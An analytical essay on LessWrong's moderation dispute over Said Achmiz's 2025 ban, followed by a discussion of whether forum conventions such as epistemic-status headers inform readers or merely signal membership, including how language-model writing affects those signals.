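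Sabien had also blocked Zack Davis, one of the list's most likely critics, from commenting on his posts. Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team later called the title "a little sketchy" for this reason, in a moderation decision that Habryka reprinted in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025). Arnold wanted everyone, even people the author has blocked, to be able to comment on posts that push for new site-wide norms. This seems right, because keeping critics off a post about the site's rules may affect every discussion, not just the one under that post.

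Bensinger was more careful and warned that people might not think all of his ideas were good. A later reviewer still found some of the items too obvious to be useful. The reviewer also disputed the idea that an argument deserves only a counter-argument. The reviewer thought that if an interest group keeps producing dishonest arguments for a harmful law, it is reasonable to repeal the law without answering each one.

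### Aiming for convergence

In *Aiming for Convergence Is Like Discouraging Betting*, Davis objected to Sabien's request that people "aim for convergence on truth". Traders in a prediction market don't try to agree with one another. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely buys when the price implies 40%, which pushes the price up. Prices may converge on a good estimate, but only because traders bet on their disagreements. If they aimed for agreement, they would have less reason to bet and the price would carry less information.

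The same can happen in an argument. Suppose one person says 90%, another says 10%, and the evidence supports 90%. If both aim to converge, they may settle on 50%, which feels cooperative but makes the better-informed person wrong.

Sabien did say "convergence on *truth*", so he wasn't asking people to compromise between their views. By including "convergence", he also asks them to make the effort to explain the truth to those who disagree, which is reasonable in a conversation. One reader spent a while trying to think of behaviour that aims for truth but not for convergence on it, and couldn't, but one example is a researcher who finds the truth alone and doesn't bother to explain it.

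It would still be a dangerous rule, because a moderator can see whether two people end up agreeing but not whether they were trying to. Someone who remains unconvinced after 20 replies may look as if they never meant to cooperate, even if the replies were bad. The superforecasters who argued about AI risk for months and hardly changed their views would have looked uncooperative too.

### From the first warning to the 2023 verdict

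Achmiz often remained unconvinced after 20 replies. He received his first warning on the rebuilt LessWrong after somebody asked why double crux had never become popular and he answered that its origin at CFAR was "an anti-endorsement". The moderators asked him to be more tactful and threatened to ban him. He told them that the site wasn't worth that much effort to him, but he stayed and didn't change his behavior.

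In 2018, LessWrong's moderators officially warned a user that they would suspend him for a month if he had another long exchange in which he demanded much more explanation than he offered.

LessWrong also encouraged authors to moderate their own posts. Since 2018, authors with 50 karma have been able to ban individual commenters from their personal blog posts, and those with 2,000 karma can also ban them from their front-page posts. A public page lists these bans. Habryka says the team watches how authors use this power, because moderators can't do all the work themselves and different authors want different kinds of discussion. Achmiz considered the power perhaps the site's worst feature for rational discussion, because it lets authors remove their critics. Eight users eventually banned him from their posts.

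In 2023 Achmiz and Sabien quarrelled across many threads. Sabien's essay *Killing Socrates* criticised Achmiz's style of commenting without naming him, and Achmiz couldn't reply on the essay's page. Arnold then suspended both men until each agreed to change his behaviour substantially, accept a technical limit, or stop commenting on other people's posts. He wrote that they were probably among the five users who drew the most complaints, but that both respected explicit rules. The trouble was that each was trying to be a good citizen of "another country", a version of LessWrong that the moderators didn't want, and rules designed for people who occasionally have a bad day don't work well on someone following a different ideal.

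Achmiz was limited to three comments per post per week for three months, and Sabien mostly left the site. Habryka says that Achmiz behaved better for a few months and then reverted.

In the summer of 2025, another author banned Achmiz from commenting on that author's posts. By Habryka's account, Achmiz and others then called the author a coward on Achmiz's own page. A further argument about authors' powers ran to some 61,000 words. On 22 August, Habryka banned Achmiz from the whole site for three years, saying he had spent around 100 hours on Achmiz in almost every one of the past seven years. He let Achmiz answer in one thread for two weeks, and after that he left the software ban off because he trusted Achmiz not to post.

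### Sneering and mutual praise

Habryka thinks an online community can go wrong in two opposite ways, one of which is a culture of sneering. In such a culture, critics never quite say what is wrong, so each reader fills in their own complaint, and everyone seems to agree without sharing a view. The members aren't trying to build anything together, so they don't need criticism that helps anyone do better.

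Habryka names a culture of mutual praise after LinkedIn. People in it protect one another's reputations and praise colleagues who praise them, so outsiders can't find out whom to trust. He imagines doctors who unite to stop a trial that would show which of them are most effective.

Habryka accepts that Achmiz helped to protect LessWrong from mutual praise, but says he pushed it towards sneering. Davis, a friend of Achmiz's who has asked him to criticise drafts, disputes this in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (May 2026), an 18,000-word reply. By Habryka's own description, sneerers avoid saying what their problem is, whereas Achmiz would explain his at length to anyone who asked. Wei Dai doubted that LessWrong would reach either extreme, because he thinks the founders of the sneering sites made them that way on purpose. Another reader worried more that posts would succeed because they sounded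 good, whether or not their arguments held up.

### Four premises

Habryka's case for the ban rests mainly on four premises:

1. A critical comment takes perhaps a fifth of the effort of an acceptable answer.
2. Readers take an author's silence as a sign of ignorance.
3. Milder measures had failed.
4. Commenters are partly responsible for the subtext that many readers find in their comments.

The first figure is Habryka's best guess. He thinks the imbalance does no harm among people who trust one another, but that a hostile critic can use it to bury any author in questions, however good the author's work is. Votes don't solve this, in his view, because after a few replies the only people still voting are moderators and a handful of users with strong feelings about Achmiz. (He says he doesn't look at individual votes and isn't sure of this.)

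Davis replies that questions are usually easier to ask than to answer, and that honest authors should welcome them. A critic who finds a mistake has helped the author by checking the work, and readers can downvote a foolish question. Neither argument accounts for how often questions reveal an error. If answering takes five times as long as asking, an author spends an hour on questions that took 12 minutes to write. That hour is worthwhile only if the questions expose an error in a post that thousands of people will read.

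Habryka quotes a 2020 comment in which Achmiz wrote that an author who ignores simple requests for clarification "should be interpreted as ignorant". Davis says the quotation gives a false impression. Achmiz explained the same day that the author needn't reply personally, because someone else could answer, or the author could do so in later work. In 2023, Achmiz told people to downvote and ignore comments they thought worthless, including his own.

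Davis also argues that silence is evidence and that no rule can change this. That is true, but the evidence may be weak. Suppose readers think there is an 80% chance that an author could answer a question. Authors who can't answer stay silent 90% of the time, and authors who can answer stay silent 60% of the time because they are busy. After a silence, the chance that the author could have answered falls only to about 73%. "Interpreted as ignorant" greatly overstates that drop, but an author who is silent under every post will noticeably lose credibility.

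Habryka asked people who criticise the ban in new posts to mention how much effort he had already spent on the subject. He worried that many readers would otherwise take his failure to reply as an admission that he was wrong.

Davis's case is strongest on the third premise. Authors who disliked Achmiz could already keep him off their posts, so Davis sees no need to keep him off everyone else's. Habryka answers that Achmiz made this hard by shaming authors who did it. Davis reviewed the comments and found them reasonable. In one, Achmiz noted that he could no longer reply in a discussion he had been part of, because he didn't want anyone to think he had run out of answers. A commenter objected that Davis and Achmiz couldn't call the tool an easy solution while publicly treating its users as cowards. Davis replied that the objection arguably applied to Achmiz, but that he himself supports the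 tool and thinks people should be free both to use it and to criticise its use.

The moderators could have tried more measures. Davis had suggested in 2025 that they publicise authors' power to ban commenters. In 2026 one commenter who objected to Achmiz's style still "didn't know that was a feature" of the site. Anna Salamon, who has run CFAR, suggested blocking Achmiz from everyone's posts by default and letting authors readmit him. This would have spared authors the embarrassment of banning him, and Davis could have readmitted him as a favourite critic.

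Habryka thinks commenters must answer for an unstated message if a substantial share of readers keep finding it and it keeps helping the commenter in disputes, but he doesn't hold them responsible for every stray misreading. He says Achmiz's questions implied that authors were foolish or negligent, and that Achmiz denied implying it whenever anyone objected. Habryka says he could have handled open disdain, because he could have argued with it.

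Davis thinks Achmiz was being polite. If Achmiz suspects that an author has no examples, asking for one is kinder than saying "I think you're bluffing", and the author may have some after all. Davis also doubts that LessWrong tolerates open disdain. When he accused the moderators of pandering to "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned that such language could lead to a ban. Davis concludes that the real offence is thinking badly of the wrong people.

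That doesn't follow. A forum can forbid insults and insinuations and still allow a critic to write "I doubt you have any examples, because the two you gave don't fit." But Davis says Habryka declined to explain which kinds of open aggression he would accept, and commenters need to know that if he is going to punish hidden aggression.

Habryka also argues for a harsh penalty because hidden aggression is hard to prove. If people gain G from an offence and moderators catch them with probability p, only a penalty greater than G/p will deter them. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. A reader objected that this calculation ignores innocent people, and Habryka agreed. The omission is serious because moderators can mistake curt criticism for hidden aggression.

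### Who complained?

Habryka wrote that many top authors cited Achmiz as a main reason for not posting. Davis found public complaints from five writers, but thinks only Sabien's clearly fits Habryka's description. Two of the other four opposed a site-wide ban or were satisfied with authors banning Achmiz from their own posts.

Earlier in 2025, Habryka had named Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich among the discouraged authors. Alexander told Davis he couldn't remember any personal experience of Achmiz. He later said he basically trusted Habryka's memory of a conversation they might have had in 2019. Falkovich had written in 2018 that he came to like Achmiz's disagreeable style once he learned it was deliberate.

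Habryka estimated that about ten active users had complained to him privately about Achmiz, far more than about almost anyone else. About a hundred other people had said the site felt hostile, mostly without naming Achmiz. Habryka said he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors, because he had seen enough of the threads himself. Davis objects that if Achmiz was driving authors away, we should expect them to complain, so by conservation of expected evidence, Habryka should have been less sure if none had.

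### "Hm."

The most disputed exchange was in 2018, under Benjamin Hoffman's *Zetetic Explanation*, a post about teaching that used yeast as an example. Achmiz quoted two passages and wrote only "Hm." beneath them. In one, Hoffman complained that ordinary teaching has no connection to how students get through their lives, and in the other, that it doesn't resemble the skills people use in stories about time travel or Robinson Crusoe.

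Hoffman asked Achmiz for his best guess at what the post meant. Achmiz replied that he had assumed Hoffman meant what he wrote, but that what he wrote seemed contradictory. He then pointed out that time travel isn't real and Crusoe is fictional.

They later argued about whether the post taught readers enough about yeast to use it. Hoffman said that a reader could now make cider from apples. Achmiz cited instructions according to which simple methods give poor results. Hoffman gave up in frustration and said he would delete such threads in future.

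Habryka presents the "Hm" as a comment that implies wrongdoing without stating it, and says that Achmiz did little intellectual work in the rest of the thread. Achmiz counted more than a dozen further comments there, totalling almost 6,000 words. Davis notes that Habryka had called one of them "a great comment" at the time and suggested turning it into a post. Davis mainly objects that Habryka describes Achmiz as dismissing Hoffman's answers without asking whether the answers deserved to be dismissed. Davis also says that disagreeing with someone isn't a punishment, because if it were, a discussion forum would consist entirely of punishment.

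One reader of Davis's post distinguished useful petty corrections from useless ones. Telling a mathematician that a sum should start at 1 instead of 0 is useful, even if the proof still works. Telling someone who says "I need to fill my car with gas" that the gas goes in the tank is useless. The reader thought the "Hm" was useless in the same way. Davis answered that people who dislike criticism have a reason to classify real corrections as useless.

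Achmiz's "Hm" is easy to answer, because Crusoe has to make things from ordinary materials and so needs to understand everyday objects well, whether or not he exists. But the tension in Hoffman's wording is real, and Achmiz could have explained it in one sentence: "You want lessons tied to ordinary life, but Crusoe's life isn't ordinary, so which do you mean?" By writing "Hm", he left Hoffman to work out the objection before answering it. That supports Habryka's complaint about effort, at least for this comment.

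The cider objection, by contrast, was specific, tested a claim Hoffman had made, and came with a source. A forum that treats such an objection as part of a pattern of abuse will lose some of its best criticism. The thread gives reason to ask Achmiz to state his objections in full, but it is poor evidence for banning him.

### What the moderators answered

Vaniver, a board member of Lightcone who had reluctantly supported the ban, replied to Davis that he had never tried to refute LessWrong's founding values. He thinks that correctness is one concern among several, and that hurt feelings matter because they affect who stays. In his view, Davis and Achmiz give hurt feelings no weight.

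His example was the Royal Society, the early English scientific society, which he says cared about its members' feelings because it needed them to keep attending and sending in data. Davis thought its success more likely came from experiments and from its motto of taking nobody's word for anything. Another commenter, who had read some of the early scientists, took a position between the two. Gentlemen of that time might fight a duel if someone doubted their honesty, so the scientists made it normal for everyone to ask how an experiment was done and to try it themselves, and since this happened to everyone, nobody had to take it as an insult.

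This is a better model for LessWrong than either side's. A request for examples stings when it comes from one man in front of his friends and enemies. Achmiz said he would have been happy for other people to ask instead. If LessWrong had asked every author, in its posting form, for one real example of what they were describing, many of Achmiz's questions would have been unnecessary, and the rest would have sounded less like accusations.

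### Rules and judgement

Software can limit a user to three comments a week or block them from commenting on an author's posts. A moderator can check fairly easily whether a quotation is accurate or whether an author has marked paragraphs written by a chatbot. Arnold reported that Achmiz had more or less asked for rules of this kind, in that he wouldn't change his style in general but would stop doing particular things if the moderators told him which.

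Most of the items on Sabien's and Bensinger's lists are hard to enforce as rules. LessWrong could require every post to state a probability, but it couldn't check that the author believes it. Goodwill, relevance and aiming for convergence are harder still to enforce, because people can fake them, or have them without seeming to. Even the 2018 warning, which looked like a rule, left a moderator to decide how much explanation was too much to demand. Habryka says that moderators must sometimes "police the vibe of your comments" without being able to say exactly which words were at fault.

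Habryka considered recruiting independent judges, but expected them to be expensive and less committed than he was. He also thinks committees tend to choose whatever is easiest to defend. He preferred to decide alone and take responsibility, so that anyone who disagreed could try to persuade the person in charge. The drawback is that he was judging his own years-long argument with Achmiz.

Alicorn, a long-standing member, would have accepted a much simpler reason for the ban, that every moderator was tired of dealing with Achmiz. Habryka agreed that this was a large part of it, but felt he owed people principles because he had inherited the site rather than founded it. Davis finds that the principles either contradict the ban or merely restate the moderators' own values. Giving Alicorn's reason would have been more honest about how much discretion was involved, but other commenters would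 have learned less about what to avoid.

Discretion is easier to accept if people can criticise it. Habryka had said that members who disagreed could write posts about it. But in September 2025, a user called Sting published a post asking which top authors Achmiz had driven away, and Habryka unlisted the post and moved the question to the comments under his own announcement. He wanted to avoid a stream of posts reopening the case and taking up more of his time. Davis looked through 80 unlisted posts and found no comparable case. Davis's own attack did appear as a post, and Vaniver answered it there.

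Part of the dispute could be settled by checking the comments themselves. Achmiz suggested going through every comment in which he had asked for examples and counting how often somebody easily supplied them. Neither Habryka's announcement nor Davis's reply includes such a count. One supporter and one opponent of the ban could each review the same random sample of 100 of those comments and independently mark whether each question exposed a real gap, had a ready answer, or missed the point.

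## Do the conventions inform readers or mark membership?

A judge could tell whether Achmiz's requests for examples were useful by reading each one and seeing what it exposed. It is harder to tell whether an epistemic status or a stated probability is useful. An author may include one after thinking carefully, or because that is how people write on LessWrong. The case for the second explanation has three premises and a conclusion:

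1. The conventions cost little to imitate.
2. Readers rarely check them.
3. Insiders reward them.
4. People who know the group's habits will therefore use the conventions whether or not they have reasoned well, so a convention mostly shows that its author knows the group.

This goes further than Klein's objection or the complaints about witty headers, because it could be true even if every author were sincere.

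### When a cheap statement can inform

LessWrong's moderators tell newcomers that a first post is a bit like a job application. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) models how employers can infer applicants' ability, which they can't see, from their education, which they can. Suppose that able workers produce 2 and the rest produce 1, and that a unit of education costs able workers 0.5 and the rest 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Able workers choose to study because they are left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 they would get without studying. The others don't, because they would be left with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Employers can then identify the able workers by their education, even if it taught them nothing. If education cost everyone 0.5 a unit, everyone would study and employers couldn't tell who was able.

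A signal works if people who have the quality it is meant to show can send it more easily than people who don't. Raemon's effort reports meet this standard better than "fairly confident" does, because people who did the work can report it most easily.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) showed that what listeners can learn from *cheap talk* depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from their own. Cheap talk is economists' term for statements that have consequences only through how listeners respond to them. Suppose an author knows what probability the evidence supports, and readers initially consider every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. Readers want to believe the right figure, but the author wants them to believe one 10 points higher. If the author states an exact number, readers will subtract 10 points, and an author who expects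 this will add more. But the author can still credibly say whether the figure is below or above 30%. Readers will then believe 15% or 65%, the midpoints of the two ranges. An author whose evidence supports exactly 30% wants readers to believe 40%, which is equally far from both midpoints, so no author gains by naming the wrong range.

If the author wanted to push readers' estimates only 2 points too high, they could credibly distinguish five ranges. If the author wanted to push them 25 points or more too high, readers could learn nothing from what the author said. Forum authors and readers mostly share an interest in being right about AI, so even statements that require no sacrifice can be informative. But authors also want attention, jobs and grants. If an author has a modest stake in the conclusion, readers may learn little more from an exact "73%" than from "fairly high".

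Both models describe a single encounter, but regular authors also have a reputation to protect. According to *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, people who turn out to be wrong can't escape blame by saying afterwards that they hadn't meant to be taken seriously. A header such as "just a guess" lets them say so in advance. This is fair when the post really is a guess, but an author who puts the header on every post again risks almost nothing by being wrong.

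### How well the premises hold

Some conventions are much easier to imitate than others. Anyone can write "my crux is X" without asking whether giving up X would change their mind. A probability is just as quick to write, but the author risks embarrassment if it comes with a date and a clear test. Restating a view so that its holders accept the summary requires knowing what they think. The first premise is therefore true of labels, but less true of conventions that give a critic something specific to test.

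Alignment papers show a similar gap between easy and demanding habits. Nearly all the papers in Navaie's pilot sample discussed their limitations. But the eight papers Navaie audited against a stricter standard, which asked for structured records of uncertainty and figures for the remaining risk, scored close to zero. Both samples are tiny, and a paragraph on limitations can still be useful. However, nearly all authors can be expected to admit that limits exist when their field asks for nothing more.

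Readers check famous forecasts, such as the figures in "AI 2027", but they scrutinize ordinary posts much less, and most authors make too few claims for anyone to measure their calibration. In the 2018 discussion of headers, quanticle admitted to ignoring most of them. Raemon replied in the same discussion that the team was considering a separate feature that would let authors attach probabilities to particular claims and other users add their own. Readers could then have seen disagreement without waiting years for an outcome.

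The evidence that insiders reward the conventions is mostly anecdotal, like the praise for Zuegel's headers. In the comments on LessWrong's first policy on AI writing, one user compared two of their own comments from the same thread. The one written with the chatbot Claude's help had 13 upvotes, and the one they wrote alone had 1. This suggests that readers reward presentation, but the two comments may have differed in substance.

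Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't make the conventions worthless, because membership can itself be evidence. Suppose that insiders' posts are sound 60% of the time and outsiders' posts 30% of the time, and that a reader sees equal numbers of both. Insiders put a header on 80% of their posts and outsiders on 10%. The chance that a post with a header is sound is

(0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3) / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 57%,

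compared with 45% for posts in general. The header has helped the reader even though its wording conveyed nothing.

The header helps only readers who can't otherwise tell who is an insider. On LessWrong, readers can check the author's name and karma with a click, and once they know the author is an insider, the chance is 60% with or without the header. The header also stops helping if outsiders learn to copy it. If they too put headers on 80% of their posts, the chance stays at 45% when a reader sees one.

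People in the field do rely on familiarity in this way. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that people he already knew were much easier to assess, whereas a stranger was "literally a random person from the internet". Relying on familiarity saves time, but it puts good researchers who don't know the local habits at a disadvantage.

### What each explanation predicts

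Both explanations can be partly true, but they predict different things.

| Question | If the conventions mainly inform | If they mainly mark membership |
|---|---|---|
| Does stated confidence track later accuracy? | Claims marked "confident" hold up more often than claims marked "speculative" | Both hold up equally often |
| Does a header add anything to the body? | Readers who see it judge the post's claims better | They judge no better than readers of the body alone |
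| What do newcomers pick up first? | Tests, sources and corrections, along with the labels | The labels, with the rest later or never |
| What do votes reward? | Headers that fit the evidence | Any header in the local style |

Nobody seems to have published a count of headers on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, or a test of these predictions. A study could start with a random sample of posts written before language models became common, and record which have a header and whether it gives a confidence level, the grounds for one, or a joke. One group of raters, who hadn't seen the headers, would pick each post's main checkable claim. A second group would judge whether that claim had held up.

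Testing whether these labels are informative would take a few hundred posts. Suppose that 75% of claims marked "confident" hold up and 60% of those marked "speculative" do. Researchers would need about 152 posts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% threshold. No single author writes that many, but LessWrong gets hundreds of posts a month. Researchers could pool posts from many authors to find out whether the labels are informative on average, but a reader still wouldn't know whether a particular author's labels are.

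Votes are harder to study, because authors may save headers for their longest or most speculative posts. LessWrong could avoid this problem by hiding the header from a random half of readers, with the author's permission. If posts scored better with a header even when it didn't fit the evidence, that would support the membership explanation. The experiment could also show whether headers help readers judge the claims more accurately.

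Researchers could study what newcomers learn first by following new accounts and noting when each one first uses a header, makes a dated forecast and publicly corrects a mistake. They would have to include people who were never accepted. Those people's rejected posts remain public with the moderators' reasons, according to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*. If rejected posts contain as many headers and probabilities as accepted ones, the moderators are presumably judging posts on something other than form.

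### Jargon and local language elsewhere

Research on other groups gives some idea of what these studies might find. *Compensatory Conspicuous Communication* (Zachariah Brown, Eric Anicich and Adam Galinsky, 2020) reports nine studies of whether people with low status use more jargon. In about 64,000 dissertations, titles from lower-ranked universities contained more jargon than titles from higher-ranked ones. That could have other causes, such as differences in subject, but the researchers also ran experiments in which they made people feel they ranked below others. Those people chose more jargon, apparently because they worried more about how the audience would judge them and less about being clear.

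If the same is true on LessWrong, words such as "crux" and "update" would be most common among people still unsure of their place, and readers who took them as signs of an insider would often be wrong. But these results concern words that have a plainer equivalent. They apply well to "epistemic status", which many authors could replace with "I'm fairly sure", but not to "I put 70% on this", which is already plain.

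*No Country for Old Members* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil et al., 2013) tracked language change on two beer-review sites with more than four million reviews between them. New members took up the community's current vocabulary during roughly the first third of their time on a site. Their language then settled while the community's kept changing, so they gradually came to sound out of date. On one site, the usual word shifted from "aroma" to "smell". Reviewers who made the switch had learned what other reviewers wrote, but hadn't necessarily become better at describing beer.

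Headers may have spread in the same way. Raemon thought they had caught on by the end of 2016, so a veteran who never uses one may have settled into an earlier style. A study that compared posts with and without headers would need to allow for when each author joined, or it might mistake a generational difference for a difference in care. People can also pick up a useful habit by copying others, as apprentices do, and understand the reasons for it later, so the beer study doesn't show that local habits are useless.

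### The forums as seen from outside

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, *First Monday*, 2024) describes people worried about existential risk from AI as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The study examines four places where this community forms: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It finds that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. It begins with an imaginary student who finds the forums, chooses a career because of them, joins an AI company, and reads research posted on the same forums in their spare time.

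Someone like this student found friends and a purpose in the same community that judges their research. This gives them an unusually strong reason to write in its style, which makes the third premise more plausible. But Ahmed and colleagues asked how the community develops and sustains itself, not whether its forecasts come true. University departments also recruit students, give them a career and publish their work, and nobody concludes from this alone that the error bars in that work are uninformative.

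Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the study was a response to the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried pouring money into a group that was already tightly knit. She kept meeting people who said they didn't agree with all the ideas of effective altruism but really liked the community. That fits the membership explanation, since such people could adopt the style without the beliefs. However, the study also came from a close circle. It appeared in a special issue for papers about power in AI that had struggled to get published, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. Its editors said they wanted peer review to be supportive, because earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative or too quick to generalise about a community.

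When somebody posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the thread drew three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to read, couldn't identify the main point, and linked to advice on keeping abstracts short. The person who posted it replied that it wasn't their paper. The third comment suggested reformatting papers for LessWrong. Nobody discussed whether the study was right. Insiders may have noticed only that an outsider had broken their rules of style, but it is just as likely that few people finished a dense introduction, and three comments are too few to tell which.

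Transformer gives more direct evidence that some alignment researchers write mainly for insiders. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, had asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. One common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others were that they didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. Authors who write for colleagues can leave a lot unexplained, and a header that only colleagues understand costs them no readers they care about. The article also credits the forums with detailed, good-faith discussions that traditional venues seldom provide. (Its publisher's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also pays for much of the research it criticises.)

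### When a machine can write the conventions

Someone who has never visited LessWrong can use a language model to add a header, a probability, a crux and a steelman to any draft in seconds. In Spence's terms, everyone can now send the signal with almost no effort. One LessWrong user called writing something yourself "a proof-of-work" that language models greatly weaken or even destroy. In the earlier example, outsiders now put headers on as many posts as insiders do, so readers can no longer learn anything from the header about who wrote the post.

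Models may also display doubt in a way that people don't. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares 75 essays by experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four language models. It separates "genuine" markers of doubt, which tie a claim to evidence or a degree of possibility, from "performed hesitancy", which only sounds uncertain.

| | Experts | Other people | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
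| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed hesitancy per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Essays that end by leaving the question open | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

The models performed hesitancy about twice as often as either group of people. They also used more genuine markers than the non-experts did, so a reader who took those markers as a sign of expertise would have ranked the models above the non-experts.

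These figures warrant caution because a language model assigned the labels, and nobody systematically checked them against human judgements. The prompts also told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks this reduced their performed hesitancy, but it could just as easily have produced it, since the human authors had no such instruction. The study classified phrases without checking the claims, so it can't show that the models were doubtful about the wrong things. The models it tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are also no longer the latest.

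*LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes what may seem to be the opposite complaint. It says that people asked about a specialised subject will usually just say "I don't know", whereas models seldom did when its author asked them about reproductive biology. Both observations could be true, because a text can be full of phrases about complexity and open questions without ever admitting ignorance of the one fact the reader needs.

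LessWrong's first policy on AI-assisted writing tried to make it take effort again. By March 2025, authors had to add significant value and vouch for everything in the text. As a rough guide, they had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or an hour on a 3,000-word post, though nobody could check the time spent. The policy also told authors to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. LessWrong admitted in 2026 that this had amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced mostly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently" on established ones. So for a while, established members got more lenient treatment than new ones.

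The revised policy covers text that a model wrote, even if a person edited it, and text that a person wrote but a model substantially revised. It exempts light editing by a model and facts or arguments that a model helped find. Software now scores every post and rejects those that seem too machine-written outside the marked blocks, whoever the author is. The policy covers edited text partly because models often add qualifiers that the author doesn't endorse, so a "may" in such a post might not express anyone's doubt.

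Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that several of his popular posts had relied heavily on a language model. He dictates a draft, has a model rewrite it in his style, and edits the result. He suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a text as much as if they had written it. A moderator replied that people are surprisingly bad at judging this about their own posts, and that even users with high karma misjudge it too often. But the moderators found nothing wrong with the four posts Nanda had listed, and the software gave all four a score of zero. The software measures how a text sounds, which is an imperfect guide to whether the author means it.

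The exemption for research leaves another gap. One commenter cared much more about whether a model had supplied the facts than about who had chosen the words. Others brought up a post on solar storms that the moderators had selected for promotion, and whose author had used language models to help with the research. A reader had shown it to an expert, who said its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". A moderator who had just defended the post then conceded that it probably contained more errors than he would have wanted, though he still thought its main thesis was fine.

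The EA Forum at first relied on authors to disclose AI use at the top of a post, much as an epistemic status relies on authors to disclose their confidence. In July 2026 the EA Forum (2026) reported that this had failed. Some people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added needless disclosures, while low-effort machine-written posts opened with a note claiming that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text. The moderators replaced the notes with automatic labels, from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written", based on a detector they considered remarkably accurate, though they gave no error rates.

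This is the closest thing to a field test of self-written labels on these forums, and it supports the signalling argument. Careless authors quickly learned to write the reassuring sentence, and careful ones overused the warning. The comparison with confidence statements is inexact because authors have a stronger motive to hide a machine's work than to misstate how sure they are. The moderators could also use detection software once they stopped trusting the notes, but no software can detect an author's actual confidence.
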